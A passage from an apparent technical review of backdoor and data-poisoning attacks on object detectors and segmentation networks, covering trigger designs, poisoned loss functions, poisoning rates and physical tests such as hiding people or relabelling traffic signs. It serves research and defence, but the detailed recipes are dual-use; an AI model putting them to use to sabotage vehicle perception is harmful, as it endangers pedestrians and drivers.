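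Ma and colleagues poisoned 20 of 14,041 training images, or 0.14%, and filmed 16 videos (10,798 frames) of people in indoor and outdoor scenes. The success rate is the share of cases in which the detector misses the person in the blue shirt. With so few poisoned images, it matters a lot which ones the attacker uses. Two randomly chosen sets of 20 gave success rates of 59.0% and 94.3% on YOLOv4. When Ma and colleagues picked mostly front-facing people and spread them evenly across scenes, three sets averaged 90.0%, 94.3% and 90.8%, although individual videos ranged from 52% to 100%. (The middle figure matches the lucky random set to two decimal places, so it may be the same set.)

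The poison transferred well to YOLOv3 (86.4%) but poorly to CenterNet (36.1%), a detector without template boxes. The result on CenterNet rose to 83.6% when the attacker selected poisoned images for that model and raised the poisoning rate to 0.2%.

This attacker doesn't need to control training, but must know the network's input size and the method used to shrink images to that size. Both are easy to guess because most developers keep the defaults. A developer who knows about the attack can easily prevent it by choosing an unusual input size or by first resizing each photograph to a random intermediate size.

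In a later study, Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*, collected about 11,800 annotated frames with T-shirts and hats as triggers. Ma and colleagues found that an attacker who controls training can overcome difficulties that arise when supplying only data, with the same small poisoning rate. The backdoor also survived when someone built a new CenterNet model on a poisoned one, with an average success rate of 78%. (Parsons and Li's Mirage brings clean annotations to LiDAR by a different method.)

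### Flooding or blinding the whole detector

All these attacks hide or invent particular objects. In *Detector Collapse*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tried to make a single trigger anywhere in the picture ruin every detection. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues who attacked LiDAR detectors.) They assume the attacker controls the whole training process and can therefore change the loss function without editing any annotations.

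For each training image $x$ with annotations $y$, the attacker also makes a copy $x_{\text{trig}}$ with the trigger. The detector then minimises

$$\alpha_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{poison}}\big(f_\theta(x_{\text{trig}}),y\big)+\alpha_2\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x),y\big).$$

The first part of the loss rewards bad output on triggered images, and the second is the ordinary training loss on clean images. Fixed weights could let one task dominate the other, so an algorithm recalculates the weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ from the gradients of both losses.

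The first version, SPONGE, floods the output with false boxes. Its poison loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{poison}}=-\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{obj}}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}+\lambda_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{box}} .$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{obj}}$ is the negative sum of the probabilities that each region contains an object, so minimising it raises those probabilities. The classification term is meant to raise the confidence of the resulting boxes so that they pass the filter for weak detections. Minimising the formula as printed would lower confidence, so the paper probably has a sign error. The last term penalises large boxes because small boxes overlap less, so non-maximum suppression keeps most of them.

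The second version, BLINDING, does the reverse. It trains the detector to lower object probabilities across the whole triggered image and to spread each box's class probabilities as evenly as possible, so that no class stands out and the filter removes the box.

Zhang and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data and placed one chessboard patch, an eighth of the image's width and height, at a random position in each test image. The table lists mAP on COCO under the stricter convention and processing time on an RTX 4090 GPU.

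| Detector | Attack | Clean mAP | mAP on triggered images | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | None | 37.4 | 33.2 | 77.0 ms |
| | SPONGE | 35.8 | 0.4 | 753.8 ms |
| | BLINDING | 36.0 | 6.6 | – |
| YOLOv5 | None | 35.3 | 32.6 | 5.1 ms |
| | SPONGE | 34.5 | 2.1 | 114.3 ms |
| | BLINDING | 34.1 | 8.5 | – |

SPONGE and BLINDING both destroy almost all useful output when triggered, and they lower clean mAP by less than two points. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, earlier attacks lowered mAP much less, but most of those were designed to affect one object per trigger, so the comparison mainly confirms that SPONGE and BLINDING have a different effect.

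The delay comes from non-maximum suppression. The usual procedure compares boxes in pairs, so its running time grows quadratically in the worst case, not factorially as Zhang and colleagues describe. A thousand boxes make about 500,000 pairs, and ten thousand make about 50 million. The reported average slowdown is roughly seven to ten times, but it includes slow runs on an ordinary processor, which obscure a larger effect on graphics cards, where YOLOv5 became about 22 times slower. At 114 milliseconds per image, YOLOv5 is too slow for a camera that takes 30 pictures a second, and a car at 50 km/h travels 1.6 metres in that time. A developer could limit the delay by capping the number of boxes that enter the suppression step, though the remaining boxes would still be false.

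SPONGE would be easy to notice once triggered, because the detector would report thousands of objects, far more than most streets contain. BLINDING is harder to notice from the output alone, because a detector working correctly also returns an empty list when the road is empty.

### Triggers that survive a change of viewpoint

Unlike a digitally pasted patch, a physical trigger doesn't always face the camera. Zhang and colleagues filmed physical triggers from five ranges of angle and five ranges of distance, with 100 consecutive frames for each, and measured the share of frames in which the attack worked. Four fixed patterns had average success rates of 27% to 52% across the angles and 27% to 38% across the distances, and none worked in the farthest range.

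They then trained a detector to respond to basketballs in general. They used an image-generating model to add varied basketballs to the training pictures, and a real ball as the trigger in the test. Success averaged 76% across the angles and 75% across the distances, and was still 40.5% in the farthest zone. But that zone extended to only 5 metres from the camera, which a car at 50 km/h covers in about a third of a second. The experiment shows that a varied natural trigger is much more robust than a fixed pattern, but not that it would work at the distances that matter for braking.

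In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of position separately. They trained DETR with a 50 × 50 pixel patch always in the top-left corner, then moved the patch across the test images in steps of 50 pixels. Averaged over six attack goals, the success rate was 94.4% in the corner but only 20.5% over all positions. For global misclassification, it dropped from 85.2% to 4.5%. In a preliminary experiment, alternating between two training positions raised the average over all positions from 5.9% to between 17% and 47%, with the gains mostly near those two positions. Shrinking one patch from its training size of 50 pixels to 10 pixels reduced its success rate from 87% to less than 10%.

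To fix this, they photographed a mug from many angles and chose a view, size and position at random for each round of poisoning. The attack then succeeded 94.2% of the time with the mug in the corner and 91.4% on average across the picture. With a larger, 70-pixel mug, the average was 87.4%. Chan and colleagues had found that random placement during training and testing hardly hurt BadDet's attacks. Together, these results suggest that dependence on position comes largely from the poisoned training images, so an attacker can fix it by changing them.

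DETOUR is presented as a practical attack, but its attacker controls the model and the whole training run, and poisons 30% of the images for misclassification and 70% for disappearance. Its reported results come from COCO photographs with mugs pasted into them. They cover changes in angle, size and position, but not the changes in lighting, blur and partial obstruction that would affect images from a camera on a moving vehicle.

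### An arrangement of objects as the trigger

A mug or a T-shirt is still one recognisable thing. Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *CIS-BA*, used a relationship between two things instead: a person under an open umbrella. Any person and any umbrella will do, as long as their boxes are in the right relative position. With $x$ running to the right and $y$ downwards, a pair counts as a trigger if

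$$y^{\min}_{u}<y^{\min}_{p}<y^{\max}_{u},\qquad x^{\min}_{u}<x^{\min}_{p}<x^{\max}_{u},\qquad x^{\min}_{u}<x^{\max}_{p}<x^{\max}_{u},$$

where $p$ stands for the person and $u$ for the umbrella. In words, the top of the person's box is level with some part of the umbrella, and the person is no wider than the umbrella on either side. An umbrella box from (100, 50) to (260, 130) and a person from (130, 90) to (210, 300) satisfy all three conditions. If the person steps 60 pixels to the right, their right edge is at 270, beyond the umbrella, and the trigger is gone.

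The attacker runs a script that searches the existing annotations for matching pairs and relabels the person as a stop sign, or deletes the person's row for a disappearance attack. In COCO, the script found 3,645 pairs in 1,779 images (1.5% of the training set). The attacker needs access to the annotations but not to the images or the training run. Zhao and colleagues have in mind a company that outsources its labelling. This is a dirty-label attack, so a reviewer who opened one of those images could see a pedestrian labelled as a stop sign.

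They tested the attack on nine real videos shot with an iPhone. In six of them, the person stayed under the umbrella while the lighting, angle and distance (up to 17 metres) varied. Misclassification and disappearance attacks on YOLOv3 and YOLOv8 succeeded in 98.8% to 99.7% of frames on average. In the other three videos, the umbrella moved around, and the averages were 95.4% to 98.0%. Attacks on the person and the umbrella at once had average success rates from 95.4% to nearly 100%.

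These are the best physical results of any attack in this group, but the footage is limited. The roughly 17,000 frames amount to less than five minutes of video, neighbouring frames are almost identical, and the three videos with a moving umbrella used two people and two umbrellas. When the conditions were not met, the backdoor still fired in 0.5% to 3.9% of frames on average, and in 11% for YOLOv8 misclassification in one video, mostly when the pair was close to the boundary.

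The detector has to learn the combination of a person and an umbrella, because neither activates the backdoor alone. In YOLOv3, Zhao and colleagues found the backdoor in the coarser 40 × 40 output grid but not in the 80 × 80 one, probably because each cell of the finer grid draws on too small an area of the image to include both objects. Because the trigger is a combination, a defence that looks for one small patch able to change the output has no such patch to find. Maps of the image regions that influenced YOLOv8's output showed no suspicious hot spot, and Detector Cleanse flagged only 5 of 30 triggered images in the misclassification attack and 1 of 30 in the disappearance attack.

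Ordinary testing should in principle do better, because people often carry umbrellas. If COCO's 5,000 validation images show people with umbrellas as often as its training images do, about 75 of them activate the backdoor. Yet mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 fell by at most 0.9 points, since these people are a small part of one class among 80. A developer who tested people with umbrellas separately would find the problem at once, but would need a reason to run that test. A trigger this common may also activate the backdoor long before the attacker intends.

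*Phantom* (Huo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) also uses two objects, but its attack works through non-maximum suppression. Suppose the attacker wants the detector to label a sheep as a dog whenever a person stands partly in front of it. During training, the attacker adds a second box, labelled "dog" and shifted to the right, to each poisoned sheep. An extra loss term, described in the supplement, trains the detector to be most confident in the person, then the sheep, then the dog.

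Suppose three boxes have the same height, each is 100 pixels wide, and the suppression threshold is 0.5. The dog box lies 30 pixels to the right of the sheep box, so their IoU is 70/130, or 0.54. With no person in the picture, the sheep box has the higher confidence and eliminates the dog box, and the output is correct. If a person appears 30 pixels to the left of the sheep, the person box also has an IoU of 0.54 with the sheep box and eliminates it. But the person box is 60 pixels from the dog box, and their IoU is 40/160, or 0.25, so the dog box survives and the detector reports a person and a dog.

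This explanation requires that boxes of different classes can suppress each other. Many detectors run suppression separately for each class, so a person box can't remove a sheep box, and a sheep box can't remove the false dog box. In those detectors, the extra loss would have to change the confidences directly.

If the added box is labeled "sheep", the detector puts the real sheep in the wrong place. To make an object disappear, the attacker adds no box and relies only on the confidence ranking. The attacker must therefore control the loss, and so the training run, as well as have access to the annotations. The attacker doesn't alter the images, and there is at most one poisoned image for every ten clean ones.

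On YOLOv8, v9, v11 and v12, attack success rates ranged from 78.5% to 89.2% on COCO and from 90.7% to 98.0% on PASCAL VOC, and clean mAP fell by no more than 0.6 points. Each COCO rate is a multiple of 1/65 after rounding, so the test probably involved only about 65 cases, and a single case would change the rate by 1.5 points. Huo and colleagues also tested the attack outdoors with real cars and pedestrians. When a person and a car overlapped enough, the detector labeled the person as a pizza or, in another version of the attack, failed to detect the person.

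The attack is very sensitive to the size and position of the trigger object. In the example, if the person stood to the right of the sheep, their box could eliminate the dog box too. Phantom fails on DETR, which has no suppression step to exploit. It should fail for the same reason on YOLOv10, the one recent YOLO version missing from that comparison.

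## BadDet+: earlier attacks measured again

The success rates reported for these attacks are hard to compare because each paper used its own tests. Dunnett and colleagues reran several of the attacks on the same detectors and data, and checked the outcome for each triggered object. Most of the attacks did worse than the original papers suggest. The same paper proposes BadDet+, a stronger attack that assumes the attacker controls the training run.

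These tests used a separate copy of the test image for each object, with the trigger on that object alone. The trigger was a blue square whose sides were a tenth as long as the object's shorter side, but never less than 4 or more than 24 pixels. Besides Faster R-CNN, the detectors included FCOS, which works without template boxes, and DINO, a descendant of DETR.

### When the true label survives

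Dunnett and colleagues added the true detection rate, the share of triggered objects still detected under their correct class, to measure how often a correct box remains beside the false one. An attack that actually replaces the label has a high success rate and a low true detection rate.

The table has their results for regional misclassification on COCO. All figures are percentages, and mAP follows the stricter convention.

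| Detector (clean mAP without a backdoor) | Attack | Clean mAP | Attack success rate | True detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS (39.2) | BadDet | 36.09 | 99.45 | 75.94 |
| | BadDet+ | 38.19 | 99.28 | 2.78 |
| Faster R-CNN (37.0) | BadDet | 35.00 | 99.48 | 44.74 |
| | BadDet+ | 36.22 | 99.45 | 3.18 |
| DINO (50.4) | BadDet | 46.08 | 99.26 | 58.34 |
| | BadDet+ | 44.69 | 97.27 | 1.54 |

With FCOS, BadDet succeeded on 99.45% of objects by the usual measure, but the detector still reported the true class for 75.94%. The two figures add up to 175.39%, so at least 75.39% of the objects had both labels. The harm depends on the software that uses the detections. A car that receives "person" and "bicycle" for the same spot would probably brake anyway, but "stop" and "speed limit" for the same sign could cause it to respond wrongly.

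The true detection rate may somewhat understate how well BadDet works. Chan and colleagues counted only boxes with a confidence above 0.5, but the definitions in BadDet+ set a minimum IoU and mention no minimum confidence. A low-confidence box with the original label could therefore count as a detection even if a vehicle's software would discard it. The detector in the rerun also trained on fewer triggered examples, because only one object in each poisoned image had a trigger, whereas the original attack put one on every object outside the target class. But more poisoning doesn't seem to eliminate double labels. FCOS and Faster R-CNN still produced them on a set of traffic-sign photographs when Dunnett and colleagues raised BadDet's poisoning rate to 100%.

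### Counting the objects that vanish

Luo and colleagues judged their untargeted attack, which shrinks the annotated boxes to zero size, by the fall in mAP on triggered images. But mAP can fall sharply even when every object is still detected. For example, if a detector finds all ten cars in a test set but also draws ten stray boxes with higher confidence, the tenth car ranks 20th among the boxes. Precision therefore never exceeds 10/20, and average precision falls from 1 to at most 0.5.

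Dunnett and colleagues found this pattern in their rerun. On FCOS, the untargeted attack made only 29% of the objects disappear, although it lowered mAP on triggered images to 4.9, which would suggest that the detector missed nearly all of them. On Faster R-CNN, 44% disappeared and mAP was 3.8. The two measures agreed only on DINO, where 98% disappeared and mAP was 0.2.

The Faster R-CNN result is a poor replication. The poisoned detector's clean mAP was 20.4, while Luo and colleagues had reported 36.9. Dunnett and colleagues give 25% as the attack's original poisoning rate, but Luo and colleagues poisoned 5% of objects, and this difference might explain the low mAP. The FCOS model had a good clean mAP of 37.6, so the point about mAP holds without the Faster R-CNN result.

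Using a fixed trigger size can also inflate an attack's measured success rate. Align, which teaches the detector to treat a patch as background, used patches of one size in training and testing. When Dunnett and colleagues scaled the patch to each object instead, Align's success rate fell from 61.8% to 38.2% on Faster R-CNN, from 56.0% to 33.4% on FCOS and from 50.7% to 32.2% on DINO. Training with patches of random sizes removed the gap between fixed and scaled triggers, and on DINO the success rate with scaled triggers rose to 79.9%. But DINO's clean mAP then fell to 38.5, twelve points below the unpoisoned detector's.

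Attacks seem to be harder with small triggers. Shrinking the patch almost disabled the DETR backdoor that Liu and colleagues trained, but the attack still worked about 70% of the time when they doubled the patch's size to 100 pixels. A trigger on a distant car or sign looks small, so we can learn little from a test with a large patch about how early the attack would start to work as a vehicle approaches.

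### A penalty for recognising the object

BadDet+ adds a term to the training loss that penalises the detector whenever it recognises a triggered object correctly. For a triggered object $i$ with true class $y_i$, the term covers every predicted box $j$ that overlaps the object's annotated box by more than a set IoU:

$$\mathcal{P}=\sum_{i,j}-\log\big[1-\sigma(z_{j,y_i}-\tau)\big],\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

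Here $z_{j,y_i}$ is the raw score that box $j$ gives to the true class, before the detector converts it to a confidence, and τ is the score above which the attacker wants a substantial penalty. If a box scores 3 above τ, then σ(3) = 0.953 and the penalty is −log(0.047), or about 3.05. If it scores 3 below τ, then σ(−3) = 0.047 and the penalty is −log(0.953), or about 0.05. The slope of the penalty equals σ(z − τ), so training pushes the higher score down about 20 times as strongly as the lower one. Boxes on objects without a trigger incur no penalty.

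The total loss is the detector's ordinary loss plus λ times the penalty. The penalty only lowers the confidence for the true class, and the ordinary loss, which depends on the annotations, determines what replaces it. If the attacker has relabelled a triggered stop sign as "speed limit", the ordinary loss raises the confidence for "speed limit" while the penalty lowers it for "stop". If the attacker has deleted the annotation, the ordinary loss lowers the confidence for every class. FCOS, DINO and YOLO score each class independently and treat a box with low scores for all classes as background, so the detector no longer reports the sign.

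Faster R-CNN has an explicit background class that competes with the others for a total probability of 1. A raw score means little there, because adding the same number to every class's score changes nothing. For this detector, Dunnett and colleagues replace $z_{j,y_i}$ with the true class's lead over its rivals, measured as log-odds:

$$s_j=\log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j},$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that box $j$ gives to the true class. If "stop" scores 4, "speed limit" 1 and background 2, then "stop" has a probability of 0.844 and a lead of log(0.844/0.156), or about 1.69. Pushing that lead down shifts probability to the other classes, and the annotation again determines which one gains. Because deleting an object amounts to relabelling it as background, the same penalty works for both attacks.

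On COCO, BadDet+ made 97.0% of triggered objects disappear with FCOS, 98.5% with Faster R-CNN and 97.6% with DINO. In the misclassification attack, as the table above shows, the detectors still reported the true class for at most 3.2% of objects. Clean mAP fell by about one point for FCOS and Faster R-CNN, but by six for DINO.

Dunnett and colleagues also argue theoretically that the penalty leaves clean predictions unchanged "to first order". They assume a linear final layer and trigger features uncorrelated with those of ordinary objects. DINO's six-point drop suggests that these assumptions don't hold well for a full detector.

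All of this requires the attacker to control the training run. The attacker starts from an already trained detector and trains it further with the extra penalty, using data in which half the images contain a triggered object. Poisoning half the images would be reckless if someone else might inspect the dataset, but it matters less when the attacker does the training and hands over only the finished weights. The attack also worked at lower poisoning rates. Its success rate on traffic signs rose steadily as the poisoning rate went from 1% to 30%, and peaked somewhere between 30% and 75%.

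### Drawn triggers and photographed ones

A square drawn onto an image file is an easy trigger to learn. In *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*, Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) put physical triggers on traffic signs and vehicles and filmed them from moving cars and drones. They concluded that ordinary digital poisoning works against classifiers but does not lead to effective attacks on detectors in the real world.

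They proposed a method called Morphing, or Morph. According to Dunnett and colleagues, Morph lays a grid over each training image and inserts objects carrying the trigger into the empty squares. The attacker therefore needs a separate collection of objects to insert, and scenes with enough empty space. In demonstration videos by Doan and colleagues, detectors label give-way signs and 80 km/h signs as 110 km/h signs, and cars as motorcycles. In other videos, stop signs go undetected.

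Dunnett and colleagues compared BadDet, Morph and BadDet+ on two sets of traffic-sign images. They trained on the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset (MTSD), with triggers added digitally, and tested on both MTSD and Doan and colleagues' Physical Traffic Sign Dataset (PTSD), which has photographs of signs with real triggers attached.

The table shows the misclassification results. Each cell has the attack success rate followed by the true detection rate, in percent, averaged over three fixed arrangements of the trigger (high on the sign, low on it, or both).

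| Detector | Attack | Drawn triggers (MTSD) | Photographed triggers (PTSD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | BadDet | 93.25 / 34.46 | 79.79 / 81.24 |
| | Morph | 59.98 / 84.16 | 76.71 / 82.72 |
| | BadDet+ | 96.41 / 6.75 | 85.16 / 44.41 |
| Faster R-CNN | BadDet | 95.74 / 85.74 | 94.06 / 99.01 |
| | Morph | 70.62 / 84.48 | 75.72 / 83.98 |
| | BadDet+ | 97.77 / 4.12 | 89.80 / 26.79 |
| DINO | BadDet | 94.05 / 5.77 | 79.83 / 22.18 |
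| | Morph | 22.32 / 41.74 | 42.12 / 34.32 |
| | BadDet+ | 95.74 / 2.00 | 81.54 / 18.53 |
| YOLOv5 | BadDet | 96.57 / 3.14 | 82.08 / 21.77 |
| | Morph | 66.37 / 31.44 | 73.71 / 30.10 |
| | BadDet+ | 91.97 / 7.54 | 67.66 / 30.90 |

On Faster R-CNN, BadDet reached 94% success with photographed triggers, but the detector also reported the true class for 99% of the signs. BadDet+ does much better, but detectors still reported the true class for 19% to 44% of signs with photographed triggers, depending on the detector, compared with 2% to 8% of signs with drawn triggers.

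The natural baseline for disappearance attacks deletes the triggered object's annotation and leaves the loss unchanged. The success rates below are for the same three trigger arrangements.

| Detector | Deletion, drawn | Deletion, photographed | Morph, drawn | Morph, photographed | BadDet+, drawn | BadDet+, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 59.02 | 14.54 | 13.21 | 15.22 | 93.77 | 59.59 |
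| Faster R-CNN | 4.21 | 0.53 | 12.89 | 7.72 | 94.90 | 61.95 |
| DINO | 94.40 | 70.28 | 64.29 | 54.87 | 97.75 | 85.16 |
| YOLOv5 | 65.05 | 35.50 | 54.37 | 50.65 | 92.95 | 65.56 |

BadDet+ was 13 to 34 points less successful with physical triggers. It still hid about 60% of photographed signs from FCOS and Faster R-CNN, while deletion hid 15% and 0.5%, respectively. The 0.5% shows that the physical trigger hides almost nothing from a Faster R-CNN that has not learned the backdoor, so the 62% for BadDet+ on that detector must come from the training.

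Morph does poorly here, although Doan and colleagues found it "remarkably successful". One possible reason is that Dunnett and colleagues changed its disappearance version to hide any sign, while the original hid one chosen class. Dunnett and colleagues' results also qualify Doan and colleagues' conclusion about digital poisoning. BadDet's poison was entirely digital, yet with DINO and YOLOv5 it changed the label on about 80% of photographed signs, and only 22% kept their true label.

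### Is poisoning alone unreliable?

Dunnett and colleagues conclude that poisoned data alone is not enough for disappearance attacks and works for misclassification only on some detectors. For disappearance, their tables support a weaker claim, that the result depends on the victim's detector. Plain deletion hid 94% of traffic signs with drawn triggers from DINO and 4% from Faster R-CNN, while DINO's clean mAP fell only from 59.3 to 56.3. On COCO, the same method hid 97% of objects from DINO, but clean mAP fell from 50.4 to 38.0, which a developer would surely notice.

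On YOLOv5, BadDet+'s added penalty weakened the misclassification attack. BadDet beat BadDet+ on both measures, with both drawn and photographed triggers, though BadDet's clean mAP was 1.5 points lower. Dunnett and colleagues suggest that YOLOv5's ordinary loss already severely penalizes any leftover confidence in the old label, so the added penalty pushes the same scores too far. FCOS and DINO use a loss that gives less weight to easy examples, and the penalty helps there.

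Dunnett and colleagues also point to how detectors match predictions to annotations in training. DINO assigns each object to one prediction, so a false label mainly affects that prediction. FCOS and Faster R-CNN spread the effect over several overlapping predictions, any of which may keep the old class. This fits the traffic-sign results but not those on COCO, where DINO still predicted the true class under BadDet more often (58%) than Faster R-CNN did (45%). They also group YOLOv5 with DINO, but YOLOv5 normally assigns several template boxes to each object, so the argument about its loss is more convincing.

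A second group also found the attack much less effective against Faster R-CNN. In their larger T-shirt study, Ma and colleagues photographed volunteers in the blue trigger shirt and left those people out of the annotations. The 502 photographs made up about 3% of the training data, and 50 more covered poor light and long distances. In 16 test videos, with people up to 10 metres away, YOLOv3 missed the person in the shirt in 98% of frames on average, CenterNet in 99% and Faster R-CNN in 14%.

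Ma and colleagues blame the random sampling of background regions described earlier. They fixed this with two changes to the training procedure:

- They kept the person's correct box, used it to find the template boxes that overlap the person by more than 0.7, and trained those as background. The person could then no longer drop out of the sample.
- They added a loss term that makes the network's internal features for the photograph resemble those for a copy with the person covered by a grey block.

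With the same poisoned photographs, average success on Faster R-CNN rose from 14% to 94%, and clean mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 was 79.8 both with and without the backdoor. Both groups therefore find that hiding objects from Faster R-CNN requires control of the training run. Attacking YOLOv3 and CenterNet required only photographs with missing boxes. Those photographs showed a real shirt on real people, which probably helped the backdoor carry over to video. The choice of scenes also mattered. Without the 50 extra photographs, average success on YOLOv3 was 86%.

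For an attacker who supplies data without knowing which detector the victim will train, "unreliable" is a fair description, but a developer using DINO or YOLO would be wrong to find it reassuring.

### Backdoors in open-vocabulary detectors

BadDet+ retrains the whole detector, but an attacker with access to the weights can also leave them unchanged and add a small set of new ones. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (Raj and Arora, 2026) does this to detectors that accept class names as text. A user types "car. bus. motorcycle.", and the detector looks for those objects, including kinds it has seen no annotated examples of. Raj and Arora mainly attacked Grounding DINO, which extends DINO by comparing image features with an encoding of the text.

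In their scenario, a user has a few hundred annotated images and pays someone to adapt the detector to them. The contractor uses prompt tuning, which freezes the original network and trains some extra input vectors. The contractor trains 50 vectors in each layer of the image encoder, four in front of each class name, and a small network that adjusts the text vectors to suit the image. Together these have about 0.2 million parameters, while ordinary fine-tuning changed 21 to 36 million.

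The dishonest contractor trains these vectors and the trigger patch together, using both clean and triggered copies of the images. The patch starts at 20% of the object's width and height, which makes it easy to learn, and shrinks to 10% for the last five of 15 passes through the data. On a set of vehicle images, this schedule gave a success rate of 79%, compared with 75% using small patches throughout and 66% using only large ones.

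Across six small datasets, the detector assigned the attacker's class to 75–100% of triggered objects. Clean mAP also rose, for example from 61.5 to 64.9 on the vehicle images, so the customer still gets a more accurate detector. On vehicles, the attack succeeded only 8% of the time when just the text vectors were tuned, and 64% when just the image vectors were. On a second detector, GLIP, success rates were 84–100%.

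The surviving-label problem appears here too. On a set of mushroom images, the attack success rate was 100%, but mAP under the true labels fell only from 90.2 to 82.3. Every mushroom outside the target class carried a trigger. If all of these mushrooms had lost their correct boxes, every class except the target would have scored zero, and mAP could not have exceeded 50. Most of the correct boxes must have survived beside the false ones, perhaps at low confidence.

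The disappearance results show that a success rate can mean little without a comparison on clean images. With only the text vectors tuned, the success rate on vehicles was 100%, but average precision for the target class was 78.57 with or without the trigger, so the trigger had changed nothing. Raj and Arora explain that a detector can score 100% by suppressing the target class whether or not the trigger is present. Their success rate counts only boxes with a confidence above 0.5, while average precision depends on how boxes rank against each other, so a detector that gives every object in the target class a low confidence can do well on both. They therefore also require average precision to fall by at least half when the trigger appears. The full attack met that test on five of the six datasets. On the sixth, a set of drone images, average precision fell only from 39.8 to 35.2.

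The backdoor was also sensitive to wording. When the user typed "Buses" instead of "Bus", the misclassification rate on vehicles fell from 79% to 71%. With "Omnibus" it was 49%, and with "A Bus" it was 4%. Raj and Arora expect that an attacker could fix this by training on several phrasings. With "A Bus", the detector rarely labelled triggered vehicles as buses, but it still often failed to recognise them correctly, and mAP was 29.4 on triggered images compared with 62.9 on clean ones.

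## Backdoors in image segmentation and lane detection

To hide a car from a segmentation network, an attacker has to change the class it predicts for thousands of pixels. In the published experiments, poisoning the training data was enough to do this, and the trigger did not have to touch the car.

### Poisoning a label map

The annotation of a segmentation image is a map $y$ with one class number per pixel. For each pixel, the network outputs a probability for each of $K$ classes, and the highest one wins. To poison an image, the attacker adds the trigger, gives every pixel of a victim class $v$ the label of a target class $t$, and leaves the other labels alone:

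$$\hat{y}_{ij}=\begin{cases}t & \text{if } y_{ij}=v\\ y_{ij} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Backdoor Attack against Semantic Segmentation Models*, write the rule more generally as a $K\times K$ table of zeros and ones with a single 1 in each row. A 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ means that pixels of class $i$ get the label $j$. For the classes road, car and sidewalk, in that order, the table that turns cars into road is

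$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\1&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Training minimises the error over all pixels, so each poisoned image contributes many wrong labels. If cars cover 5% of a 512 × 1024 pixel street scene, relabelling them changes about 26,000 pixel labels.

Most of the later studies use three measures:

- Clean mean IoU is the IoU for each class, averaged over the classes, on images without a trigger.
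- The attack success rate is the share of victim-class pixels in triggered images that the network assigns to the target class.
- Accuracy on the other pixels is the mean IoU in triggered images with the victim pixels left out. It shows whether the trigger has changed only what the attacker wanted or has ruined the whole output.

Because the success rate is measured in pixels, large nearby objects dominate it. Suppose a triggered image contains a near car of 40,000 pixels and a distant one of 400. The success rate is 99% if the network labels only the near car as road, and 1% if it mislabels only the distant one. A rate of 90% could also mean that a tenth of every car is still labeled correctly, which might be enough for the vehicle to brake. None of the segmentation studies below counts how many whole cars disappear.

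### The first segmentation backdoor

Li and colleagues (not the group behind Anti-Backdoor Learning) were the first to show that this kind of poisoning works. Their attacker supplies data but has no part in the training. They trained three networks on ADE20K, a dataset of varied indoor and outdoor scenes, with two kinds of trigger. One was a black line, eight pixels thick, at the top of the image. The other was any wall already in the scene, so the attacker edited only the annotations.

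Labelling every pixel of the triggered images "wall" gave a success rate above 99% when 10% of the data was poisoned with the black line. Relabelling only the people, as palm trees, was harder. Even with almost 20% of the images poisoned, it succeeded on only 78% to 83% of pixels when the line was the trigger and 72% to 76% when the wall was. Networks trained on clean data never labelled people as palm trees. Poisoning lowered mean IoU on clean images by at most 0.6 points.

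Neither trigger is practical on a road. An attacker can't draw a line across the top of a vehicle's camera image without tampering with the camera. The wall trigger would activate constantly in ordinary scenes, because Li and colleagues poisoned every training image that contained both a wall and a person, nearly a fifth of the training set. Still, the line changed the predicted class of people it didn't touch, which the next attack exploits.

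### Why the trigger can be somewhere else

A small patch of grey pixels could belong to a road, a wall or a car door, so segmentation networks use the surrounding image to classify it. The part of the image that can influence a pixel's predicted class is called that pixel's receptive field. A trigger outside the receptive field can't change that prediction, however much data the attacker poisons.

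Abbasi, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *ConSeg*, describe how the widely used DeepLab networks enlarge the receptive field. An ordinary 3 × 3 filter combines each position with its immediate neighbours, while an "atrous" filter skips some positions in between. In one dimension, its output at position $i$ is

$$z[i]=\sum_{k=-1}^{1} w[k]\,x[i+rk],$$

where $x$ is the input, $w$ holds the three weights and $r$ is the rate. The filter always has three weights, but it spans $2r+1$ positions. With $r=12$ that is 25 positions, and if each position summarises a block of 8 × 8 pixels, the filter reaches across 200 pixels of the photograph. DeepLab runs several rates side by side and joins the results. PSPNet, another common design, averages features over regions as large as the whole image, and some transformers let every patch of the image draw on every other patch.

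These mechanisms are meant to improve accuracy, but they also let a trigger on the pavement affect the labels predicted for a car's pixels. BadDet's global attack similarly used a trigger in the corner of the image against detectors, but its results were weak or hard to interpret. Segmentation is probably a better target because the network is trained to use context at every pixel of every training image.

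### Hiding cars with a picture beside the road

In *Influencer Backdoor Attack on Semantic Segmentation*, Lan, Gu and colleagues (2023) required the trigger to lie outside the victim class, the objects the model is made to mislabel, but allowed it anywhere else in the image. They assumed that an attacker can place a printed picture by the roadside but can't control where the cars will be. In the main experiments, they relabelled cars as road in Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from 50 cities. The trigger was a Hello Kitty picture of 55 × 55 pixels, about 0.6% of the image.

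The baseline attack puts the trigger in a random place. Lan and colleagues then tried two ways to strengthen the link between the trigger and the cars.

Nearest-neighbour placement puts the trigger as close to a car as possible. For each candidate position $c$ of the trigger's centre, the attacker computes the distance to the nearest pixel of the victim region $V$,

$$d(c,V)=\min_{p\in V}\lVert c-p\rVert_2 ,$$

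discards positions more than 60 pixels away, and uses the closest one that remains.

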